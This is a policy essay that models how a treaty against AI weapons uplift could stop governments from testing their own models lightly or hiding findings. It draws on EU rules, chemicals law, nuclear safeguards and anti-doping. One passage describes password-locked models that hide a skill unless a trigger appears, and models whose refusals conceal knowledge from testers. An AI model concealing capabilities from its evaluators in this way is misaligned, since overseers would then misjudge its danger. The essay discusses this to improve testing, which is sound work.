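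The act requires notification, testing, incident reporting and security whatever the tests find, but how much mitigation a company owes depends on the risks it has identified. A weak evaluation can therefore still save it money on mitigation. The act tries to prevent this by requiring protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", but the meaning of that phrase is highly debatable.

### What automatic duties do to the cost of testing

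The earlier cost formula shows what happens if every duty in the hypothetical treaty begins at a compute line. The state now pays the full cost of the duties, 100, for every model above the line. The formula assumes that the duties remove the harm from uplift, so the only other cost is the test:

- Thorough test: 2 + 100 = 102
- Light test: 0.5 + 100 = 100.5

Light testing now saves the state only 1.5, the difference in price between the tests, instead of 11.1. The state gains nothing from either avoiding or learning the results, so unless it had another use for them, it would run the cheapest test it could, or none.

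The larger problem is the expense. In the earlier example, the chance of uplift was 30%, and uplift that nobody dealt with did 40 of harm at home and 100 abroad. Leaving the model alone would therefore cause 0.3 × 140 = 42 of harm on average. Spending 100 to prevent that harm isn't worthwhile, and wouldn't be unless the chance of uplift were above about 71%.

Not all of the 100 is a loss to the world, however. When a state notifies its rivals or admits their inspectors, the rivals gain part of what it loses. Restricting a harmless model mostly destroys value, although competitors pick up some of the customers. It would therefore make sense to require notification and inspection from the compute line, and restriction only after a finding.

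Such a split can work even though one duty still depends on the result. Suppose the automatic duties cost 50 and do nothing to reduce the harm, and a positive finding brings another 50:

- Thorough test: 2 + 50 + 0.27 × 50 + 0.03 × 60 = 67.3
- Light test: 0.5 + 50 + 0.03 × 50 + 0.27 × 60 = 68.2

Thorough testing now costs the state slightly less than light testing. With these values, light testing is cheaper only while the part of the cost that depends on a finding stays above about 54. If only 20 of the 100 were automatic, the state would still save 6.3 by testing lightly. The EU's duties resemble this split, and whether they make enough of the cost automatic depends on how expensive mitigation is compared with everything else.

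### Presuming danger until a test clears the model

The second design imposes the duties automatically but lets a state escape them by testing well. It relies on a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats something as true until the party concerned shows otherwise.

European chemicals law moved in this direction in 2007. Until then, companies could keep selling roughly 100,000 substances already on the market before September 1981 without new tests, and the authorities had to gather evidence against a substance before they could do much about it. A manufacturer that looked for harm was likely to create evidence against its own product. The REACH regulation reversed this with an article titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year may not sell it in the EU until it has registered it and supplied data on its properties. The amount of data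 required increases at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

Under REACH, a company cannot sell a substance in the EU without submitting the required data on it. But REACH does not presume that a substance is dangerous, and registration does not require proof that it is safe. A treaty that copied the rule exactly would only oblige a state to submit some test results.

The AI Act comes closer, because a developer may try to rebut the presumption about its model. The European Commission's guidelines close several loopholes that a treaty's drafters would also need to close. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the developer succeeds but the facts later change substantially, or the information it gave proves misleading, it must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse the decision.

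The guidelines also say that safeguards do not justify removing a model from the systemic-risk class. In a weapons treaty, the same rule would stop a state from clearing a model by testing only the version that refuses dangerous requests.

A treaty ban on weapons assistance would need a fixed level of uplift, not the moving threshold used in the European presumption. That presumption covers models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. A developer can therefore rebut the presumption by showing that its model has fallen behind the leaders. But a model that helps a novice build a virus is no less dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

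### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

AI companies have sometimes applied a similar presumption to themselves. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. High means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the matching safeguards anyway.

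OpenAI did the same with a more serious danger in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security, monitored Astra during training and testing, and paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet the new requirements. On September 1, after further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that finding, it would have worked on Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days.

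In this case the precaution proved justified. Nobody has shown publicly whether it was justified for ChatGPT agent, and the Hong trial, which studied leading models that same summer, was inconclusive on whether they gave novices uplift. OpenAI also wrote these rules itself and can change them.

OpenAI's approach is also hard to copy because the company relied on tests it had already run when it said it could not rule out the danger. If a treaty's duties began when preliminary results looked worrying, a government would have a reason not to run the preliminary tests, as it does under the doctrine of willful blindness. The presumption should instead begin at a compute threshold, which a model crosses whether or not anyone has tested it.

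### The cost of testing under a presumption

Suppose the duties apply to every model above the threshold unless a thorough test finds no uplift. A light test cannot exempt a model, so a state that runs one pays for both the test and the duties, a total of 100.5. A state that tests thoroughly still pays 30.8, as it would under the simple treaty.

| What the state does | Duties follow a positive finding | Duties always apply | Duties apply unless a thorough test clears the model |
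|---|---|---|---|
| Light test | 19.7 | 100.5 | 100.5 |
| Thorough test | 30.8 | 102 | 30.8 |

The presumption therefore costs an honest state nothing extra. It only makes light testing expensive.

It also changes the effect of a penalty for lying. With a sanction of 300 for proven knowledge, the state still loses only 25.4 by testing in secret and filing a false clean report, so it would rather lie than test honestly. But a heavier sanction no longer pushes it into light testing, where it now loses 100.5. Above 400, honest testing becomes the choice with the smallest loss. That is a very heavy sanction, and it would have to be heavier still if the chance of exposure were below the assumed 20%.

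### Whether a test can clear a harmless model

The figure of 30.8 assumes that a thorough test always clears a harmless model. Critics can reasonably object that tests seldom rule out uplift, so the presumption would leave many harmless models restricted.

Let c be the chance that reviewers clear a model after a thorough test finds no uplift. The state's expected cost from testing thoroughly is then 102 − 71.2c. Even if c is only 10%, this is 94.9, compared with 100.5 for a light test, so the state still has an incentive to test thoroughly. But nine out of ten harmless models would stay restricted after a thorough test.

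The size of the trial partly determines how high c could be. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task unaided, and the treaty clears a model only if the trial rules out a doubling of that rate, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups lies below 10 percentage points. If the model has no effect, the standard error of the difference is √(0.18/n), with n people in each group. With 77 people in each group, about the size of the Hong trial, the standard error is 4.8 points, and the trial would clear the model only 54% of the time. With 200 in each group, the standard error is 3 points, and the trial would clear it about 92% of the time.

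A model that doubled the success rate would pass only about 2.5% of the time in a trial of either size. A small trial helps a state avoid duties that apply only if it finds uplift, but usually leaves the duties in place if the state must rule uplift out to escape them.

A trial with a few hundred participants can therefore answer part of the objection. The trial must be larger if fewer novices succeed unaided. Hong and colleagues saw 6.6% succeed unaided, and at that rate a trial would need about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, to have a 90% chance of clearing a harmless model.

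Testers who are bad at eliciting a model's abilities learn little about them, even from a large trial. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators halt development when tests show danger and also when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. Outside experts would review the justifications. They add that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions, so the rule might stop a large part of the industry.

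They are more hopeful about deliberate misuse, which is what a weapons-assistance ban covers. Testers may be able to show that their elicitation was adequate if they have a version of the model without safety training and can train it further, while the public has only monitored access. That advantage disappears when a company lets anyone download the model, because an attacker can then do whatever the testers did and keep improving on it for years. The objection therefore has a reasonable answer for closed models but a much weaker one for open models. China, which has many of the leading open models, would have good reason to oppose the rule.

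Trials are also slow. The Hong trial took a whole summer, and a company may replace its model before a larger trial ends. A treaty could reduce this problem by letting one clearance also cover the company's weaker models, provided none of them has had extra training in a subject such as virology.

### Models that slip under the line

Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, and the relationship between the two changes as developers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. A tonne of a chemical precursor, by contrast, makes as much poison today as it did in 1997.

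Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 separately. The researchers could explain an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold for the largest models, mostly from one design change, but less than 100-fold for small models. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in December 2025 that the compute later developers need to match older models' benchmark scores might be falling 60-fold a year.

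| Estimate | Gain per year | Time until a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP fits under 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Less than 1.5-fold | More than 5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.2-fold | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 2.2 years |
| Scher | Up to 60-fold | As little as 7 months |

The lower estimates are based on how well a model predicts text, while Scher's is based on scores on tests of ability, which a developer can also raise with better data or by imitating a stronger model. Scher's measure is probably more relevant to weapons uplift, but it is also the least settled.

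*Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways a developer can get leading capabilities while staying under a compute threshold, without waiting for better algorithms: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and letting a model do more computing each time it answers. None of the regimes the paper reviews attaches a duty to the computing a model does when it answers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

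The European rules have an especially wide gap for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The European Commission does not count the compute that went into the large model. A company could train an unsold model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, use it to train a successor with 5 × 10²⁴, and report only the second figure, plus the compute used to generate any private training data. A treaty could close this gap by covering any model that a developer distills from a covered model. It would be harder to deal with a developer that had secretly copied the answers of a foreign competitor's model.

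Some capable models are already under the European compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10²⁴. Its draft agreement would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²². It would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would directly address the erosion of compute thresholds but goes much further than most governments would accept to prevent weapons uplift. The agreement is meant to prevent AI that far surpasses humans, so its thresholds are not estimates of where uplift begins.

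Nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four name a compute threshold, and the level above which they would prohibit training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

The usual answer is to change the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, though, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary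 legislation* (2026).

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to single out the most advanced models should raise it as leading developers use more compute, while one that wants to catch every model able to help with a virus should lower it as algorithms improve. A weapons treaty has the second purpose, and its parties could agree in advance to a schedule of cuts so that no government has to win a new negotiation every year.

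If such a schedule started at 10²⁵ FLOP and lowered the line by two-thirds each year, the line would reach about 1.2 × 10²³ after four years. The Commission regards 10²³ as typical for a model with only a billion parameters. Training a model at that level would take about 70,000 chip-hours on the chips in the Commission's example, and renting them would cost well under a million dollars. The treaty would then cover mostly harmless work by universities and small companies all over the world, and inspectors would struggle even to find it all.

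According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This helps when a small model is well known for its abilities, but somebody has to notice them first. Below the line, a duty therefore depends on a finding again, which gives a government a reason not to look for those abilities.

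Counting distilled models and lowering the line on schedule might keep a compute threshold useful for some years. Neither would make it permanent.

### Who decides that a test was adequate

A presumption of weapons uplift discourages light testing only if a light test is not enough to rebut it. Someone has to decide which tests are thorough enough, and by accepting light ones they can restore the incentive that the treaty removed.

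Under REACH, a company gets its registration number after a check that its file is complete. The European Chemicals Agency examines the quality of the data later, and only for some files. In 2018, two German government agencies reported that about a third of the files they had examined for chemicals sold in the largest volumes did not meet the requirements. The companies had generally kept selling the chemicals in the meantime. A company could therefore enter the market with poor data, and the same could happen with a thin report on an AI model.

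The formula gives an idea of how strict the reviewers must be. If they mistake a light test for a thorough one with probability a, a state that tests lightly can expect to pay

100.5 − 80.8a.

This falls below the 30.8 for a thorough test only when a is above about 86%. Reviewers who caught one light test in six would therefore be good enough.

That result depends on two conditions. The first is that thorough tests usually clear harmless models. If reviewers accept only half of these tests, a thorough test costs 66.4, and light testing is the better choice whenever it has more than a 42% chance of being accepted. Reviewers who are very hard to satisfy make thorough testing less rewarding, so they also have to be better at recognizing light testing.

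The second is that a state gets only one attempt. If it could submit a light test and run a thorough one only if the reviewers rejected it, it would have little to lose by trying the light test first. With these values, and ignoring the delay, doing so is worthwhile if the chance of approval exceeds about 5%. A treaty could prevent this by making a state wait before it tried again. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, developers of models that the Commission has designated must wait six months before they ask for a reassessment.

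Who reviews the tests matters more than either condition. In the EU, a developer in Paris has to persuade the Commission, not the French government. The United States and China have no comparable body above them. If each government judged its own tests, a would be 100% and light testing would cost 19.7, the same as under the simple treaty. The government could report its results truthfully and would only have to claim that its two days of red-teaming were thorough.

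## Duties to test, leniency for reported findings, and discovery by outsiders

A presumption of danger fails if governments approve their own tests, and even with an outside reviewer it burdens many harmless models. Drafters who could not get such a rule accepted might keep duties that begin only when uplift is found, but change what a government gains or loses by testing. They could require tests of a certain quality, treat a state more leniently if it reports uplift itself, or make outsiders more likely to discover uplift that the state has missed or hidden.

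### What a duty to test would have to specify

The IAEA's Additional Protocol already contains a loosely worded duty to look. A state must declare the nuclear fuel-cycle research it funds or controls. For private research on sensitive subjects such as enrichment, Article 2.b requires the state only to "make every reasonable effort" to provide the information. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes this contrast.

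The softer wording makes sense, because no government knows about every private laboratory. But the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain how to fill in a declaration in far more detail than how to find the research that belongs in it. An entry should give the project's title, its objectives and an address precise enough for inspectors to find on a map. The guidelines don't specify whether a government should survey its universities or write to its engineering firms. A state with no such research to report enters "Nothing to Declare", and it can do so without having asked any companies.

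An AI treaty that required "every reasonable effort" would leave room for two days of red-teaming. A stricter clause might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| What the clause fixes | Possible requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The most capable version, without refusals and with the tools a user could connect, plus the version on sale | Testing only a model that refuses |
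| Elicitation | Methods at least as strong as those of the attackers the ban is meant to stop | Giving up after a weak first attempt |
| Expert time | 5,000 hours of specialist work for each kind of weapon | Hiring two virologists for a week |
| Sample size | A 90% chance of detecting the banned level of uplift | Trials with too few people |
| Stopping | A plan registered in advance and a report on every trial begun | Ending a trial when the early data look bad |
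| Retesting | A new test after extra training or new tools | Relying on results for an older version |

Five thousand hours is about what ten specialists work in three months. Two virologists hired for a week would supply 80.

The clause has to cover both versions of the model because testing each one measures something different. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* describes a small demonstration in which two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each answered 70–75% of a set of weapons-related chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A tester who looked only at refusals would have greatly underestimated o1's knowledge.

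The clause should also specify the trial's statistical power and let the number of participants depend on the task. If a model doubles a success rate of 10%, a trial needs about 263 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase. If the treaty simply required 263 people per group, a government could choose a harder task that only 2% of novices complete unaided, and the trial would then detect a doubling only about a quarter of the time.

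A state breaches this duty by testing badly, whatever its model can do, so even a modest penalty could deter bad testing. In the earlier formula, light testing saved the state 11.1. If reviewers recognized half of all light tests, a penalty of just over 22 would cancel that saving, compared with the sanction of more than 400 needed to deter lying under the presumption.

### Jamaica before the London Olympics

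Sport has had this kind of duty for decades. National anti-doping agencies test their own country's athletes, although the country can lose a medal and a star athlete if a test comes back positive. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports bodies set up in 1999, writes the common rules and checks whether the national agencies follow them.

Jamaica won eight of the 12 individual sprint medals at the 2012 Olympics in London. The next year Renee Anne Shirley, a former director of Jamaica's anti-doping agency, published its monthly testing figures. An Associated Press story in the Jamaica Observer (2013) reports that the agency ran 96 tests at two competitions in May and June 2012. Outside competitions, where testers can surprise athletes in training, it ran ten tests in February, one in April and none in the other five months before the Games.

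WADA confirmed "a significant gap of no testing" and said it had learned of the gap only from Shirley, after the Games. No rule had required the Jamaican agency to tell anyone. The Olympic committee's former medical director said he might have tested the Jamaican team differently if he had known.

The agency's chairman, Herbert Elliott, called Shirley's figures lies, then conceded that not all of them were. He said the agency had no money when he took over in February 2012 and 400 of its test kits were out of date. Most of the athletes were training abroad, he said, and he had asked the sport's world governing body to test them there. That body says it tested Jamaica's leading athletes extensively, including Usain Bolt, who has never failed a test, more than 12 times that year.

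Jamaica tested lightly, but the evidence that this was strategic ignorance is thin. The Jamaica Observer's *Jamaica may be barred from Rio 2016 Olympics* (2013) quotes Shirley complaining that officials "believe Jamaica does not have a problem". If so, they lacked the suspicion that strategic ignorance requires. The shortage of money is a weaker excuse than it first appears, though. The agency carried out 60 of its 71 out-of-competition tests for 2012 after the London Olympics, when Shirley had taken over, so a determined director could evidently get testing started quickly.

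WADA warned that Jamaica could miss the 2016 Olympics and announced an "extraordinary" audit, which Jamaica at first put off. The threat appears to have worked. WADA's director general, David Howman, later said that Jamaican officials had "done exactly what we've asked", according to AP's *WADA*. But Jamaica had far more to lose from its exclusion than the Olympics did, and the United States and China would not be in that position under an AI treaty.

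### Whether minimums produced real testing

Since 2015, WADA has set minimum levels for certain specialized laboratory analyses. Each minimum is a percentage of the tests an agency plans to conduct in a sport (WADA 2020). An agency that plans few tests therefore has to run few of these analyses, so the percentage alone would have done little to prevent Jamaica's months without testing.

Athletics has a stricter rule. Since 2019, athletes from the countries with the highest doping risk have needed at least three no-notice tests outside competition, at least three weeks apart, in the ten months before a major event. Those who fall short can't compete. In 2024 the sport extended similar requirements to four more countries. According to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *World Athletics Approves AIU's Request for Tougher Testing for Four Federations*, the tests had to cover blood and urine, runners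 in events of 800 meters or longer also needed a test for the blood-boosting drug EPO, and the first test had to happen by May 19.

The rule produced more tests. It barred 18 athletes, including 10 Nigerians, from the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 (Firstpost, *Eighteen athletes including 10 Nigerians barred over drug test standards*). Nobody was barred from the world championships a year later, although seven Ukrainians received exemptions (World Athletics, 2022). The strongest evidence comes from Brazil. More than half of the 55 Brazilians who competed at both the 2022 and 2023 world championships had no out-of-competition tests in the ten months before those events, and warnings brought no real improvement. Once the minimum applied to Brazil, only three of its athletes had fewer tests than the rule required before the Paris Olympics, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman* (2024).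 A sports court let all three compete.

Some anti-doping agencies did more than the rule required. Before the Paris Olympics, athletes from Kenya and Ethiopia averaged about seven drug tests each, more than twice the minimum, which is hard to explain if the agencies only wanted to comply.

It is much less clear whether the extra tests caught more people. The ten countries under the rule accounted for 3,783 tests before Paris, of which 15 (0.4%) were positive. *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* (2024) finds that the number of samples worldwide rose by 35% between 2012 and 2019, while positive findings rose by only 6%. Frequent testing may have deterred athletes from doping, or agencies may have tested the wrong people at the wrong times. The article can't separate these explanations because nobody knows how many athletes dope, and the estimates it cites range from 0%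 to 73%. It advises agencies that want to detect doping to improve their planning before they collect more samples.

An AI treaty would face the same problem. Reviewers can count a testing team's hours but can't easily judge its skill. WADA partly addresses this in anti-doping by sending its accredited laboratories samples whose contents it already knows, some disguised as ordinary athletes' samples. An AI treaty body could similarly give testers a model with a hidden ability and check whether they find it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), training them to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password. A little further training on good examples often recovered the skill without the password. A national institute that repeatedly missed planted abilities could not expect its partners to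 trust its negative findings.

WADA can also act against a poor testing program without waiting for a doping scandal. The Ghanaian Times' *WADA formally warns Côte d'Ivoire* explains that an insufficient or badly planned program counts as a significant failure. A national agency with such a program can be put on a watchlist, and its country can lose the right to host competitions if nothing improves.

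India's anti-doping program shows how a monitor can undermine its own rules. The country's anti-doping agency roughly doubled its annual testing between 2019 and 2025, from about 4,000 samples to 8,000. Dawn's *Tougher dope testing for Indian athletes as federation banished to highest-risk bracket* reports that athletics then moved India into its strictest category because the country had ranked among the top two for violations. Part of that record may reflect better detection, and an agency has a reason to find less if more findings bring more duties. The Athletics Integrity Unit also acted because it judged India's domestic program too weak for the risk.

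In AP's *WADA is challenging India to clean up doping issues* (2026), WADA's president, Witold Bańka, says he would be happier to see India's count of doping cases rise, and that a sharp fall may signal weak testing. A treaty body for AI could likewise suspect weak testing if a state never reports uplift from its own models when comparable foreign models provide it.

### Leniency for states that report

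Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that corporate liability can discourage a company from monitoring its employees, and she and Reinier Kraakman proposed a remedy in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Excusing a company completely for good monitoring would go too far, because the company would then pay nothing for the crimes that remain, so it would have less reason to prevent them in other ways, such as changing a bonus scheme that rewards fraud.

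Arlen and Kraakman therefore favor a partial discount. A company always pays something for a crime, but it pays much more if it failed to monitor, report or cooperate. The discount must outweigh the added risk of punishment from monitoring and reporting, or a sensible company will still prefer not to monitor.

Under a treaty, a state could earn the discount by running an adequate test and reporting uplift before anyone else discovered it. Suppose this halves the cost of its duties, C, from 100 to 50. A thorough test then costs the state 17.3, compared with 18.2 for a light one, even if the discount also applies to uplift found by a light test. The thorough test loses this narrow advantage if the discounted duties cost more than about 54.

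South Korea received something like this treatment when the IAEA's Board declined to find it in non-compliance after its disclosures. But the Board had promised nothing in advance, and a government deciding whether to investigate needs to know what consequences it will face if it discloses what it finds.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promises leniency to companies that report their own violations. Under its 1995 audit policy, revised in 2000, a company that finds a violation through a regular audit can avoid the entire punitive part of a civil fine. It must disclose the violation within 21 days, before regulators or others would have found it, and normally correct it within 60 days. If the company found the violation without systematic checks, the punitive part is reduced by 75%. The EPA can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the law, and the policy excludes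 violations that did serious harm.

The EPA's policy of leniency for companies that disclose violations has a mixed record. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the disclosed violations were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and often concerned paperwork. A government might similarly report uplift in an obscure model but not in its national champion's best one. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Leniency therefore seems to work best when companies already expect enforcement.

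In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), however, the same two researchers found that facilities which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Because companies choose whether to disclose, some of this improvement may be due to the kind of company that comes forward.

### Whether leniency weakens prevention

Critics can object that a treaty shouldn't go easy on a state whose company sells a dangerous model. The objection is decisive if leniency means looser restrictions on the model. Suppose the looser restrictions leave half the harm in place. A state that finds uplift then loses 70, made up of 50 in duties and 20 in harm at home, while a state that misses it loses only 60. Light testing again gives the state the smaller loss, 18.8 against 22.7, and the model stays partly available to attackers.

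The discount should therefore come from the other duties. The treaty could keep a notification confidential, send inspectors from neutral countries instead of rivals, or help pay for repairs to the model. The EPA's policy similarly forgives much of the fine but still requires the company to fix the problem. But if restricting the model accounts for most of C, drafters may have too little left to discount.

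Leniency could also make governments less careful before a test. Not counting the test itself, a state that tests lightly under the simple treaty can expect to lose 64 if its model has uplift, compared with 51 under leniency and a thorough test. The state therefore has somewhat less reason to make its company remove dangerous virology papers from the training data.

But better detection matters much more in this example. On the earlier figures, the uplift that a light test misses causes an average worldwide harm of 37.8 (0.27 × 140), and thorough testing would reduce this to 4.2. Even if leniency made governments so careless that every model gave uplift, the average harm with thorough testing would be only 14.

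### How outsiders find out

States also need a reason to fear that their silence will be exposed. Insiders and exiles have often revealed what official monitors could not. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons program and that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected. WADA learned about Jamaica's missing drug tests from Shirley.

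Whistleblowers are most useful against concealment, because they can reveal only what somebody knows, and in a case of strategic ignorance there is no finding to reveal. But a scientist may know that the ministry refused to supply the unrestricted model or canceled a trial after a worrying pilot. Investigators usually lack such evidence of motive.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects some employees of large developers who report serious dangers. A treaty would need to protect government testers too. Many of them handle classified results, so they would need a lawful and confidential way to report to the treaty body. Intelligence agencies would strongly resist such a channel.

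Inspection on request is a second route. Wasil and colleagues write that a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can begin within 12 hours of notice. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Requesting an inspection means accusing another government, which is a serious step and can prompt an accusation in return.

Twelve hours' notice is also a poor fit for AI, because a proper trial takes months. But inspectors could quickly seal an exact copy of the model for later testing and check the records of the official test to see how many specialists worked on it, for how long, and with which version of the model.

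Under a treaty, states could also pay independent researchers to test openly released models, using methods published in advance. Such testing requires no government's permission. Rival states also have a strong motive to test each other's open models thoroughly, although the accused government will call the results biased. Outside testing would affect China most, because so many of its models are open, and it might lead a government to press its companies to keep their models closed. That would have some benefit for limiting weapons uplift, because a company can still withdraw a closed model after release.

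If these measures together raised q, the chance that outsiders expose unreported uplift, from 0.2 to 0.7, the state would lose 32.3 by testing thoroughly and 33.2 by testing lightly. Thorough testing has the smaller loss only when q exceeds about 0.66. A chance that high might be realistic for an open model that hundreds of laboratories can examine, but it seems very optimistic for a closed model whose testing is classified. For closed models, the treaty would therefore have to rely on a heavier sanction or some other measure.

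### Who employs the testers and who bears the losses

The formula treats the state as one decision-maker, but a treaty could take some choices away from the officials who want tests to find nothing. In the mad cow case, the decisive retest happened because an inspector general could order it without the agriculture secretary's consent.

The main American and British testing bodies both belong to departments that also promote technology companies. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and divided those roles between two new agencies. An independent AI tester would need its own budget, a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss, and a legal right of access to the unrestricted model. Moving testing to an intelligence agency would separate it from trade promotion but make the findings easier to conceal.

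Sport has been slow to take this step. The BBC's *Athletics drug-testing report a wake-up call, says Wada boss* reports that a WADA working group criticized national agencies' lack of independence in 2013. The group's chairman, Dick Pound, complained in Play the Game's *Pound points to lack of incentives to catch drug cheats* (2013) that sport's governing bodies had few incentives to catch cheats. Thirteen years later, another working group recommended that a host country's agency no longer plan the tests at major events or choose which athletes to test. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) says the Olympics already work this way. The host's agency would still help with logistics and education.

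Another approach is to reduce the champion's losses without changing anything about the tester. Many governments compensate farmers for animals culled during disease outbreaks, partly to encourage them to report sick ones. A treaty fund could similarly cover half the cost of restricting a model after a state reports uplift. For the state, this would have the same effect as halving C, without weakening the restrictions.

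In the example, other countries would gain from paying this compensation. An average payment of 13.5 would induce the state to test thoroughly, which would cut their own expected harm by 24, from 27 to 3. Such payments are much harder to imagine politically, because the American Congress would have to help compensate a Chinese AI company. Companies would also have an incentive to exaggerate what a restricted model would have earned. A government could instead compensate its own AI company, which would reduce the company's lobbying against tests but not the country's total loss.

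### Comparing the designs

Each design undermines a different part of the argument for light testing.

| Design | What it changes | What a state can still exploit | Would a powerful state accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties above a compute line | Duties no longer wait for a finding | Small models below the line | Perhaps for notification, hardly for restriction |
| Presumption of danger | Only a good test removes the duties | Lenient reviewers | Unlikely with a foreign reviewer |
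| Duty to test | A thin test is itself a breach | Unskilled elicitation that meets the minimums; false reports | Perhaps, if it keeps control of the test |
| Leniency | Finding uplift costs less | Reporting minor models only | Most likely |
| Outside discovery | A clean report is less safe to rely on | Closed models and secrecy laws | Inspections least likely; open-model tests need no consent |
| Independent tester | Officials with a stake no longer run the test | Budgets and appointments | Possible at home, since foreigners gain no access |
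| Shared losses | The champion bears less of the cost | Inflated claims | Unlikely between rivals |

None of the last five designs is sure to stop a state from testing thoroughly in secret and filing a clean report. Secret knowledge reduces the harm at home, so if a design makes honest testing only slightly better for the state than light testing, lying is still the state's best option. An honest report is better for the state than a lie only if the duties burden it less than the remaining harm at home and the expected sanction combined.

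In the next table, a "duty to test" carries a penalty of 40 for an inadequate test, and reviewers catch half of all inadequate tests. The rows marked "300 for proven lying" use the heavier sanction from the earlier example and assume that any exposure of a secret finding proves the state knew.

| Treaty | Honest thorough test | Light test | Secret test and clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple treaty | 30.8 | **19.7** (official tests only) | **14.6** |
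| Duty to test | 30.8 | 39.7 | **14.6** |
| Duty to test, 300 for proven lying | 30.8 | 39.7 | **25.4** |
| Leniency (C = 50) | 17.3 | 18.2 | **14.6** |
| Outside discovery (q = 0.7) | 32.3 | 33.2 | **29.6** |
| Leniency, 300 for proven lying | **17.3** | 18.2 | 25.4 |
| Outside discovery, 300 for proven lying | **32.3** | 33.2 | 67.4 |
| Leniency and some outside discovery (q = 0.4) | **17.9** | 23.6 | 20.6 |

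A duty to test does the most to discourage light tests, but it doesn't discourage lying, because a state can carry out the required test and then misreport the result. Even tripling the sanction for lying doesn't deter it while a state loses 100 by reporting a finding honestly. Once leniency halves that loss, any sanction above 150 for proven lying is enough to deter it.

The last row is the most practical option. It needs no special sanction for lying and raises the chance of exposure only to 40%, which whistleblowers and preserved copies of models might achieve even for some closed models. Adding the duty to test would widen the gap between honest and light testing from 5.7 to 25.7. The wider gap would be useful because these numbers are guesses, and a treaty shouldn't depend on a margin of one or two units.

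The assumption about proof matters for the rows with the heavier sanction. An independent laboratory that finds uplift in an open model shows that the model is dangerous, but not that its government knew. Proof that it knew has to come from documents or people, so whistleblowers deter lying more than outside tests do. If only two of every seven exposures came with proof, the loss from the secret test in the second-to-last row would be 40.4 instead of 67.4, which is still more than the loss from the honest test.

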